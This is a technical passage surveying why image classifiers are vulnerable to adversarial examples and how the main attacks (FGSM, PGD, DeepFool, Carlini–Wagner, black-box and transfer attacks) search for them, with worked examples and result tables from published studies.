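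Other experiments suggest that vulnerability comes from input dimensions that add little information. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), networks became more vulnerable when images of digits or clothing were given a border of plain grey pixels. The same happened with higher-resolution photographs of dogs and churches, although the number of dimensions along which the photographs varied stayed almost constant. One plausible reason is that training does little to even out the random initial weights on pixels that never vary, yet an attacker can change those pixels. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that robustness mostly fell as input size increased on three small-image datasets, but that very small inputs were also less robust under every attack except Carlini–Wagner.

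These results suggest that steep directions come more from the classifier than from the data. A network with more input dimensions can be sensitive in more directions, and ordinary training does not remove unneeded sensitivity.

### Random networks and their small adversarial examples

The $\sqrt{d}$ calculation concerns the gradient at the input, but an attacker also needs the gradient to stay roughly the same all the way to the boundary. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that the gradient is this stable in fully connected networks with independent Gaussian weights and one output, whose sign decides the class.

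Scale the input so that its length is $\sqrt{d}$. With high probability, the output is then no larger than some constant, and the gradient is no shorter than another. The gradient also hardly changes within a ball whose radius grows with the width of the narrowest layer. A step of constant length along the gradient therefore flips the sign. Relative to the input, the length of the step is at most

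$$\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}{\lVert x \rVert_2} \le c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/p)}{d}},$$

where $p$ is the accepted probability of failure and $c$ depends on the depth. The network behaves almost like a random linear function over this distance.

The theorem requires a fixed depth and a narrowest layer whose width is at least a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. The constant $c$ can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues also show that if the depth grows as a suitable power of $d$, the output is nearly the same for all inputs and does not change sign.

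Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they reuse the same few weights at every position. An earlier theorem showed that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples, but at a larger distance and without a way to find them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that for at least 95% of random draws of the weights, a single gradient step of constant length changes the class. If most input values are not close to zero, this step is again of order $\lVert x \rVert_2/\sqrt{d}$. No general result could guarantee a distance of smaller order, since even a random linear function requires a change of that order.

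Daniely and Mehalel's proof requires a fixed depth, a limit on how much the number of channels may grow from layer to layer, and convolutions that wrap around at the edges. The activation function must have a continuous second derivative, which allows smooth versions of ReLU but excludes ReLU itself. They expect the result to hold for ReLU too.

The quantity $\lVert x \rVert_2/\sqrt{d}$ is the root-mean-square input value, which is around 0.5 for CIFAR-10 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. The boundary of the ordinary ResNet-50 was less than 0.5 away from all 100 images. This comparison is rough because the theorems don't specify the constants, but it gives no sign that ordinary training moves the boundary away from the inputs. Bartlett and colleagues say it is an open question whether trained networks are vulnerable for the same reason as random ones.

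### Why random noise rarely finds the steep directions

A nearly linear function is also remarkably stable under random noise. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, consider an image at distance $\epsilon$ from a flat boundary and noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $r$ around the image. The probability that the noise crosses the boundary is at most

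$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

for $n$ inputs. With 3,072 inputs and noise ten times as long as the smallest adversarial change, that is about one in ten million.

They then measured the effect on real networks. For each test image whose classification a gradient attack could change, they tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to 2, 5 or 10 times the length of the successful attack. The table gives the share of test images vulnerable to the attack and, of those, the share whose classification changed under at least one random perturbation. All the networks except the two for ImageNet distinguish only two classes.

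| Dataset | Inputs | Open to attack | Noise up to 2× | Noise up to 5× | Noise up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 0.36% | 5% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 0.17% | 3% | 41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97% | – | – | 1.4% |

The pattern is as expected, but the CIFAR-10 figure of 41% is far too high for a flat boundary. If each attempt has a one in ten million chance of success, 2,000 attempts should succeed for about 0.02% of images. An attack that overestimated the distance to the boundary by a factor of two would account for most of the discrepancy, and a boundary that bends towards the image might too.

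Sutton and colleagues use two overlapping balls to explain how a classifier can be accurate, stable under noise and vulnerable at the same time. Each ball represents one class and has radius 1. Their centres are $2\epsilon$ apart, with a flat boundary halfway between them. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any given plane through its centre, so almost every point is on the correct side of the boundary and about $\epsilon$ away from it. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, 10,000 dimensions and points distributed uniformly in each ball, the classifier misclassifies fewer than two points in a million, but a change slightly longer than 0.05 can fool it on nearly all points.

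The gap between the points and the boundary hides the weakness from random noise. In a variant where the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the dimension $n$ grows, random noise causes errors at a steady rate. The probability of crossing the boundary also no longer vanishes as $n$ increases if each pixel receives noise of a fixed size, because the total length of the noise then grows like $\sqrt{n}$.

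Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, show how learning from few examples can leave a predictor vulnerable to small adversarial changes. In their linear model, one strong input coordinate determines the label and the other $d$ coordinates are irrelevant. A predictor learned from one example inevitably gives some weight to that example's irrelevant coordinates. Suppose $d$ is 100,000, the strong coordinate has a variance of 1,000, and the labels have a standard deviation of 1. The irrelevant part of a new input has a length of about 316 but typically shifts the best such predictor's output by only 0.29. An adversarial change of length 3.16 to the irrelevant coordinates shifts it by 0.91. Test error averages over random inputs, so it can be low while this sensitivity remains high, and removing the sensitivity takes more training examples.

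### Steep directions as predictive features

Adversarial examples made on one trained network often cause errors in another, so trained networks must share some of their steep directions. Two random networks should have unrelated steep directions, because these depend on each network's particular weights. The obvious common source for trained networks is the data.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposes that these directions carry real information about the class. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation within the budget. Ordinary training rewards a network for using every useful feature, including those that a small perturbation can reverse. The uniform brightness shift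 in the striped-image example was one such feature.

Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

1. Take each CIFAR-10 training image and pick a target class at random.
2. Perturb the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigns it to the target class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, a picture of a dog might now have the label "ship".
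4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. It had learned something about real ships from perturbations that people can barely see. One objection is that the perturbations might also contain traces of robust features, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this sort. In a second version of the experiment, each original class had a fixed target class, so all dogs were given the same new label, such as frog. The visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, yet the network trained on these images still reached 43.7% accuracy.

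The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the second dataset, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned the most from that dataset.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that predictive features do not explain all adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these "adversarial bugs" and estimate how common they are. For each attacked network, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights. They attributed a perturbation to features of the data if it also changed the average output of the four, and otherwise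 to a quirk of the attacked network. On ordinary networks, a sizable share of successful attacks with very small perturbation budgets exploited quirks, while attacks with larger budgets mostly exploited features.

Perturbations designed not to transfer were also fragile. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, the network returned to the correct class for 86% of them, whereas ordinary PGD examples kept the wrong class 95% of the time. The method assumes that whatever several networks share comes from the data, so a weakness common to all networks of one architecture would also count as a feature.

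Crawford and colleagues also question a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images made networks somewhat robust. But in the replication, robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, and the rebuilt images still contained fragile features.

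Two other papers dispute what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that they are of little use to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. They may therefore be shortcuts specific to training with labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and a change to one disturbs others. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18 they showed only that adversarial training changed superposition, so the evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes from the toy models.

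### The size of the region a network calls "cat"

The newest explanation concerns all the images that a network would assign to a class, including unrecognizable ones. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all images to which it gives a cat probability above 0.9. To sample from this set, they start with uniform random noise and follow the gradient of the log-probability upwards, keeping the pixels in their legal range, until the probability passes 0.9.

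They estimate the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal axes:

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The ratio is 100 if the samples vary equally along 100 axes and not at all along the rest, and close to 1 if one axis dominates. The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the second distance exceeds the first by more than 10% with probability $1.1^{-d}$, which is 83% for two dimensions and 15% for twenty. The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with $d$, so for high-dimensional sets it gives only a lower limit on $d$.

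| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks tested | about 250 | about 150 or more |

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions nearly fills the space of images, so every image has a piece of every class nearby. To quantify this, they model the set as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position in the $D$-dimensional unit cube. Two random points in the cube differ by a variance of 1/6 in each coordinate. The $D - d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent contribute this variance in full, and the others contribute only what lies beyond the ellipsoid's effective radius $R$:

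$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distance}^2] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2.$$

For $D = 3072$ and semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. (The formula gives only 11 for the full-dimensional ellipsoid, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere and so leaves out the effect of the short axes.) In this model, high dimension brings the set closer, but an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 still cannot reach it, because the distance is about 7 and the longest change within that budget has an L2 length of 1.7.

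The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. More robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and gradient ascent had to travel further from noise to reach them. ImageNet networks showed a similar trend. Dimensions also differed between classes within a single network. In one of the most robust networks, the samples for deer, dog and horse had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140. People could recognise the animals in these samples, while samples from high-dimensional sets looked like noise.

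There are several reasons to doubt that the correlation is causal. Strictly, each of these sets has all 3,072 dimensions, because an image with a cat probability of 0.95 can change slightly in any direction without falling below 0.9. The same holds for the images that people would call a cat, since faint noise does not turn a cat into something else. The estimates measure how evenly the samples spread, which depends on where the samples start. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so the ordinary network's value of 3,060 may show little more than that the ascent stopped almost immediately. If so, the estimated dimension and the distance from noise largely measure the same thing.

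The threshold of 0.9 also affects ordinary and robust networks differently. Ordinary networks often give correctly classified test images a probability above 0.95, while robust ones give them 0.6 to 0.7, so the sets for robust networks contain only unusually confident predictions. Multiplying the logits by ten would enlarge those sets without moving any decision boundary. Adversarial training could also lower the dimension and raise the robustness without one causing the other. A direct test would be to train a network to have low-dimensional sets without using adversarial examples, and then attack it. Salvatore and colleagues propose reducing the dimension through training, but they trained none of their 18 networks to do this.

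## Using sensitivity to search for adversarial examples

For most images, a classifier's output changes steeply in some directions, but random noise almost never points along them. The input gradient gives such a direction, but it is exact only at the image itself and changes on the way to the decision boundary. The main attacks on image classifiers differ in how far they follow one gradient before computing the next. Some search for any adversarial example within a fixed limit on the perturbation's size, and others search for the closest one.

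A first-order estimate can overstate the distance to the decision boundary, as it does for a network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and the margin $2 - a^2 - b$, ignoring the legal range of pixel values. At (0.5, 0.5), the margin is 1.25 and its gradient is $(-1, -1)$, so the estimated L2 distance to the boundary is $1.25/\sqrt{2} = 0.884$. The nearest boundary point is (1.107, 0.774), which is only 0.666 away. The estimate is a third too large because the margin falls faster as $a$ grows, which bends the boundary towards the starting point.

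### One signed step

The fast gradient sign method follows the first gradient for the whole budget:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L(x),$$

where $L$ is the loss on the correct class. If the network were linear, no other perturbation within the same L-infinity budget would do more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this case with a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25.

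The method can also be optimal on a curved margin. In the example, a budget of 0.5 moves the input from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1) on the boundary, which no smaller L-infinity budget can reach. The slope in $a$ doubles along the way, but the attack uses only its sign, which doesn't change.

The attack fails if the margin's slope in an important input is zero or has the wrong sign at the starting point. At (0, 0.5) the margin has no slope in $a$, so the attack changes only $b$. With a budget of 1 per input, it ends at (0, 1.5), where the margin is still 0.5. Also moving $a$ by 1 in either direction would have lowered the margin to −0.5.

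### Many short steps within the budget

Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes a new gradient after every step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L(x_t)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest point that is within the budget and the legal pixel range. For an L-infinity budget, $\Pi$ clips each pixel separately. For an L2 budget, the attack usually steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to length $\alpha$, and shortens the total perturbation if it exceeds the budget.

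Suppose the L2 budget in the example is 0.68, slightly more than the true distance to the boundary. A single step of that length from (0.5, 0.5) leaves a margin of 0.057, so the class does not change. Three steps of length 0.34, with projection, end at (1.057, 0.890) with a margin of −0.007, so the class changes. Each new gradient gives more weight to $a$, which turns the path towards the nearest part of the boundary.

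The steps have to be long enough that together they can cross the allowed region. A random starting point may be at one edge of an L-infinity box, with the opposite edge $2\epsilon$ away, so ten steps of $\epsilon/4$ are enough but ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ are not. If the steps are too long, the attack keeps jumping over the best point instead of settling on it, because a signed step changes every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ even where the slope is tiny.

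Random restarts help when the gradient at the original image is misleading. If PGD starts exactly at (0, 0.5), it never changes $a$, however many steps it takes. With a random start, $a$ is almost certainly nonzero, and the attack pushes it outwards to 1 or −1, which both have the same margin.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each of several images, they started projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget. The runs ended at many separate maxima of the loss, about as far apart as random points within the budget, but the losses at these maxima were very similar. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so that gradient may be a poor guide to the loss elsewhere in the region.

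Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that the experiment could not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss. Agreement between restarts is also weak evidence of success, because all the runs use the same loss and gradients and may fail for the same reason.

### Stepping to the estimated boundary

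PGD tests one budget at a time. To find the smallest perturbation for each image, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned the first-order distance rule into an attack. Each step goes straight to the point where the boundary would be if the margin were linear:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \frac{g(x_t)}{\lVert \nabla g(x_t) \rVert_2^2}\,\nabla g(x_t).$$

With several classes, DeepFool computes a margin $g$ against each other class and picks the one whose estimated boundary is closest. For an L-infinity budget, it changes every pixel by $g/\lVert \nabla g \rVert_1$ in the direction that lowers the margin. It repeats this step until the class changes, then increases the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the image is across the boundary.

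In the example, the first step goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.125, 1.125), where the margin is −0.39. The class has changed, so DeepFool stops and returns a perturbation of length 0.884, not counting the extra 2%. If the margin had flattened out on the way, the step would have fallen short and DeepFool would have taken another, but it doesn't shorten a step that goes too far.

A binary search back towards the start finds the boundary at (1, 1), 0.707 from the start. The remaining error is in the search direction. The gradient at (1, 1) is $(-2, -1)$, and the point closest to the start on the boundary's tangent line there is (1.1, 0.8). This point is just across the boundary, and its distance from the start is within 1% of the shortest distance to the boundary.

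| Procedure | End point | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| First DeepFool step | (1.125, 1.125) | 0.884 |
| Search back along the same line | (1, 1) | 0.707 |
| Projection of the start onto the tangent at (1, 1) | (1.1, 0.8) | 0.671 |
| Nearest boundary point | (1.107, 0.774) | 0.666 |

The gradient at the decision boundary is a better guide to the shortest path than the gradient at the original image. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) uses this idea. At each step, its attack makes a linear estimate of the boundary and pulls the step towards the original image's projection onto that estimate. Whenever the attack crosses the boundary, it moves back towards the image. Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the attack found adversarial examples closer to the original image with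 a small pull than with none. Random restarts begin at half the distance from the original image to the closest adversarial example found so far.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with two earlier attacks on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's L2 length for DeepFool, 2.4% for the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues, and 12% for the fast gradient sign method. On a laptop, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, the optimisation method over 50 seconds, and the fast gradient sign method 0.18 seconds. The comparison of perturbation sizes is unfair to the fast gradient sign method, which is designed for L-infinity budgets and used one budget for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

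### Changing a few pixels

An attacker may prefer to change a few pixels a lot instead of all pixels a little. The number of changed pixels is called the L0 size of the perturbation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, rank pixels by the Jacobian. If $F_t$ is the output for the class that the attacker wants, the score of pixel $i$ is

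$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j \ne t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

provided that brightening the pixel raises the target output and lowers the sum of the others. Otherwise the score is zero.

Few pixels have both a positive slope for the target class and a negative slope for the other classes combined, so the attack looks for pairs whose summed slopes meet both conditions. For example, one pixel might have a slope of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes combined, and another might have slopes of −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies alone, but their slopes sum to 4.5 and −5.9. The attack sets both pixels in the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats.

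This example is possible only with logits. Class probabilities sum to one, so the slopes of the other classes sum to minus the target's slope. A single pixel's score is then the square of the target's slope, and searching for pairs does little more than pick the two pixels where that slope is steepest.

On MNIST, the attack turned digits into a chosen wrong class 97.1% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. It extrapolates each slope across the pixel's whole brightness range, much further than an attack that changes every pixel faintly. Recomputing the Jacobian after changing each pair of pixels limits the error, but the attack never undoes an earlier change that proves unnecessary.

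### Trading size against margin

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead treat the search as an optimisation problem with two goals, a small perturbation and a changed class. For a target class $t$ with logit $Z_t$, their L2 attack minimises

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big\{\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big\}.$$

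With $\kappa = 0$, the second term stops decreasing once the target class has the highest logit. A larger $\kappa$ produces adversarial examples that the network misclassifies with more confidence. The attack keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 by writing each one as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$ and optimising over $w$.

The constant $c$ controls how heavily the objective penalizes remaining in the original class. In the two-input example, with $c = 0.4$, the optimum is at (0.83, 0.70), where the margin is still 0.61. For any $c$ above about 0.55, the optimum is the nearest boundary point, (1.107, 0.774). In a real network, a large $c$ can make the first steps move towards the easiest change of class regardless of the length of the perturbation. The attack therefore uses binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works, and can restart from random points no further from the original input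 than the best example so far.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the second term on 1,000 MNIST attacks. For a randomly chosen target class, the logit version above always succeeded, while the same formula with probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its perturbations were on average 25% longer than those of the logit version (4.35 instead of 3.47). Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, although in their results three functions of the probabilities often failed.

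The difference comes from the functions' slopes. For one of the probability-based functions, the average slope was about a millionth at the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example, so a value of $c$ large enough to start the search is far too large near the boundary. The logit changes almost linearly along the same path, so one value of $c$ works throughout.

The comparison used 20 values of $c$ and 10,000 steps for each, although 1,000 steps per value were usually nearly as good. The changes this search finds can be so small that rounding pixels to the brightness levels of an image file undoes the attack. Carlini and Wagner therefore rounded their results before counting successes. They could still change how Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, classified an image by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

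Carlini and Wagner's method needs a workaround for norms that are hard to optimize with gradients. For the L0 norm, it runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixels that matter least and runs the attack again on the rest. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), it repeats this until the L2 attack fails, then returns the last successful adversarial example.

### Combining attacks to estimate the distance

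No single search finds the closest adversarial example for every image, so the best current estimates combine several. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) run a pool of minimum-distance attacks and keep the shortest successful perturbation for each image. These distances give robust accuracy at every perturbation budget at once, because an image whose closest known adversarial example is 0.3 away counts as robust for budgets below 0.3 and vulnerable otherwise.

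An attack's score is the fraction of the whole pool's reduction in average robust accuracy that it achieves. Suppose there are two images, and the shortest distances the pool finds are 0.2 and 1.0. Averaged over budgets from 0 to 1.0, robust accuracy is then 60%, a reduction of 40 percentage points. An attack that finds distances of 0.3 and 1.0 leaves an average of 65%, a reduction of 35 points, so its score is 35/40, or 0.875.

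A greedy procedure then builds an ensemble that needs less computation. At each step, it gives more computation to the attack that improves the average score most per added pass through the network. Some attacks contribute with only 100 or 200 passes, while others use the maximum of 1,000. The researchers compared these ensembles with AutoAttack, which tests one fixed budget at a time, on 13 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

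| Norm | Passes per image | Networks on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 4,000 | 12 of 13 |
| L1 | 4,000 | 8 of 13 |
| L1 | 12,000 | 13 of 13 |
| L-infinity | largest count at any tested limit | 10 of 13 |

AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes at its reference budget, so the L2 ensemble also needed fewer passes in the worst case. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking.

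The score measures performance relative to the pool, not to the true shortest distance. If the pool for the two-input example contained only DeepFool and the search back along its line, the shortest distance in the pool would be 0.707, which is 6% longer than the true one. Adding attacks can only shorten the estimate, and its remaining error is unknown.

### Searching without gradients

A black-box attacker has to estimate the slopes from queries, and may face a limit on their number or rate, as Papernot and colleagues point out. If the interface returns scores, central differences would take 301,056 queries for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, but a rougher estimate is much cheaper. The attacker tries $n$ random directions, measures how much the margin changes along each, and adds up the directions weighted by those changes. With $d$ inputs, the cosine of the angle between this estimate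 and the true gradient is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + d/n}}.$$

If the interface returns only a class label, most queries near the original image are useless because the label does not change. The attacker therefore works at the boundary:

1. Start from any image that the network assigns to another class.
2. Use binary search on the line to the original image to find a point on the boundary.
3. Make small random changes to that point. Add up the changes that lead into the other class and subtract those that lead back. The sum approximates the direction perpendicular to the boundary.
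4. Use this direction to move along the boundary towards the original image, then repeat from the second step.

In the two-input example, an attacker could start from (2, 0.5) and use binary search to find the boundary at (1.225, 0.5), a distance of 0.775. If the attacker has the exact perpendicular to the boundary at that point, projecting the original point onto the tangent there gives a distance of 0.671, which matches the gradient-based refinement to three decimals.

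Each label provides only one bit of information, but at a flat boundary labels require only 1.57 times as many directions as scores for the same accuracy, because the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about $1/\sqrt{1 + \pi d/(2n)}$. The table shows the number of directions needed for an estimate within about 60 degrees of the true gradient. An attacker who follows such an estimate has to travel twice as far to reach a flat boundary as one who follows the true gradient.

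| Image | Inputs | Directions, with scores | Directions, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 261 | 411 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 1,024 | 1,608 |
| 224 × 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 50,176 | 78,816 |

Each direction takes one query, plus one shared query at the centre if the attacker uses scores. The number of queries needed for an estimate of a given quality grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and the attacker needs that many again for each new estimate. The binary search adds few queries, since 15 are enough to narrow the position from 10 units to 0.0005. It has to be about this precise because a random change of length 0.1 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image only 0.0018 toward or away from the boundary. If the position error were larger, it would determine the labels instead of the direction being tested.

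These figures assume that the boundary is flat at the scale of the random changes. An attacker can also use fewer queries and accept a worse direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, a hundred queries that return scores give a direction whose cosine with the gradient is 0.18, so the attacker has to travel about 5.6 times the shortest distance. The attacker can also try only coarse patterns, such as blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. This reduces the number of directions for the photograph by a factor of 64, but increases the distance eightfold if the gradient is spread evenly over all patterns. The saving is worthwhile if much of the gradient is in the coarse patterns.

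### Perturbations that work on many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a network's answer on many images. An attacker can prepare it in advance and apply it to new images without gradients or queries. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) describes the original method as combining DeepFool perturbations from many images, one after another, into a single pattern. The result is typically much larger than a perturbation for one image, because it can use only directions that the images share. If a shared direction has a cosine of 0.2 with each image's own gradient, a perturbation along it must be five times as long as one along the gradient to reach a flat boundary.

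Curvature can create shared directions that the gradient does not reveal. In the two-input example, all points with a positive margin and $b \ge 0$ have values of $a$ between −1.41 and 1.41, so increasing or decreasing $a$ by 2.83 takes every one of them to the boundary or beyond. Yet at $a = 0$ the slope in this direction is zero.

Jetley and colleagues looked for such directions in four convolutional networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each class, they used DeepFool to move images of other classes to the boundary of that class, averaged the Hessians of the margin at the boundary points, and computed the directions of greatest curvature. As they added more of one of these directions to the images, the network assigned more of the images to the class. Subtracting the direction often had the same effect. For example, a faint diamond pattern made one network classify a deer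 as a frog.

They then found a simpler way to obtain similar directions. They put the DeepFool perturbations of many images into one matrix and computed its singular vectors. When they projected ordinary images onto the span of the leading vectors, the networks still classified many of them correctly. The networks evidently used these directions to recognise ordinary images, as we would expect if adversarial perturbations are predictive features.

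Another experiment shows that a perturbation can fail because its norm is too small, even if its direction is useful. Jetley and colleagues made DeepFool perturbations for AlexNet at its usual input size of 227 pixels per side, then shrank the perturbed images to 200 pixels and enlarged them again before classification. The share of images whose class changed fell from 100% to 33%. Doubling the norm of the perturbations raised this share to 77%, and multiplying the norm by ten raised it to 98%. Even then, the norm of the perturbations was only about 2% of the norm of the images.

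### Transfer between networks

A black-box attacker can also run a gradient attack on a substitute network and submit the result to the target. Whether the attack transfers depends on how similar the two networks' gradients are, and under an L-infinity budget their signs matter most. If the target is equally sensitive to every input and the substitute's gradient has the correct sign for 55% of them, the correct changes outnumber the wrong ones by 10% of the inputs. The perturbation then has a tenth of the largest possible effect. With 3,072 inputs, that is still about 5.5 times the typical effect of random signs, but matching a direct attack requires ten times the budget.

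Adversarial examples often transfer unevenly between networks. In an early test, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits on an ordinary network and on an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the digits made on the ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those made on the adversarially trained network.

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested recent transfer attacks on 500 photographs that all the networks classified correctly. The substitute was an ordinary ResNet-50, and the targets were three ordinary networks with other architectures (ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B). The table gives the average success rate. A targeted attack succeeds only if the target network returns the class the attacker chose.

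| Attack | Any wrong class, 16/255 | Any wrong class, 4/255 | Chosen class, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| P2FA (2025) | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| AWT (2025) | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| MEF (2026) | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| OPS (2025) | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

OPS, which varies the input while it computes the attack, is clearly the strongest. The first column makes transfer look much easier than the other two. A change of 16/255 to every pixel can damage an image enough to cause errors in many networks, even if those networks share no steep direction. The choice of substitute also matters. With an adversarially trained Swin-B as the substitute and a budget of 16/255, plain PGD averaged 78.5% on four ordinary networks. The study did not include attacks that combine several substitutes, so its figures are not an upper limit.

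### Adversarial sensitivity maps

Wang and colleagues try to explain why some networks share adversarial examples by comparing where the networks are sensitive. An adversarial sensitivity map replaces each component of the loss gradient with respect to the input with 0 if its magnitude is at most $10^{-5}$, and otherwise with its sign, 1 or −1. The similarity of two networks is the cosine between their maps for the same image, averaged over 100 images. For example, the maps $(1, -1, 0, 1)$ and $(1, -1, 1, 0)$ have a cosine of 2/3.

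The main comparison covered four ordinary classifiers and four adversarially trained ones. The average similarity between two networks was close to zero unless both were adversarially trained, in which case it was consistently positive, even if their architectures differed. The adversarially trained networks' maps concentrated on recognisable parts of the image, while the ordinary networks' looked like noise. Three adversarially trained image encoders for question-answering models showed the same pattern.

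Transfer only partly matched this pattern. With a budget of 4/255, PGD examples made on one adversarially trained classifier fooled other adversarially trained classifiers 5.8% of the time on average. Direct attacks succeeded on only 14% to 42% of the images, so Wang and colleagues divide each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target. This ratio ranges from 10% to 32% for pairs of adversarially trained classifiers. For examples made on the ordinary ResNet-50 and tested on other ordinary networks, the equivalent ratio is about 3%.

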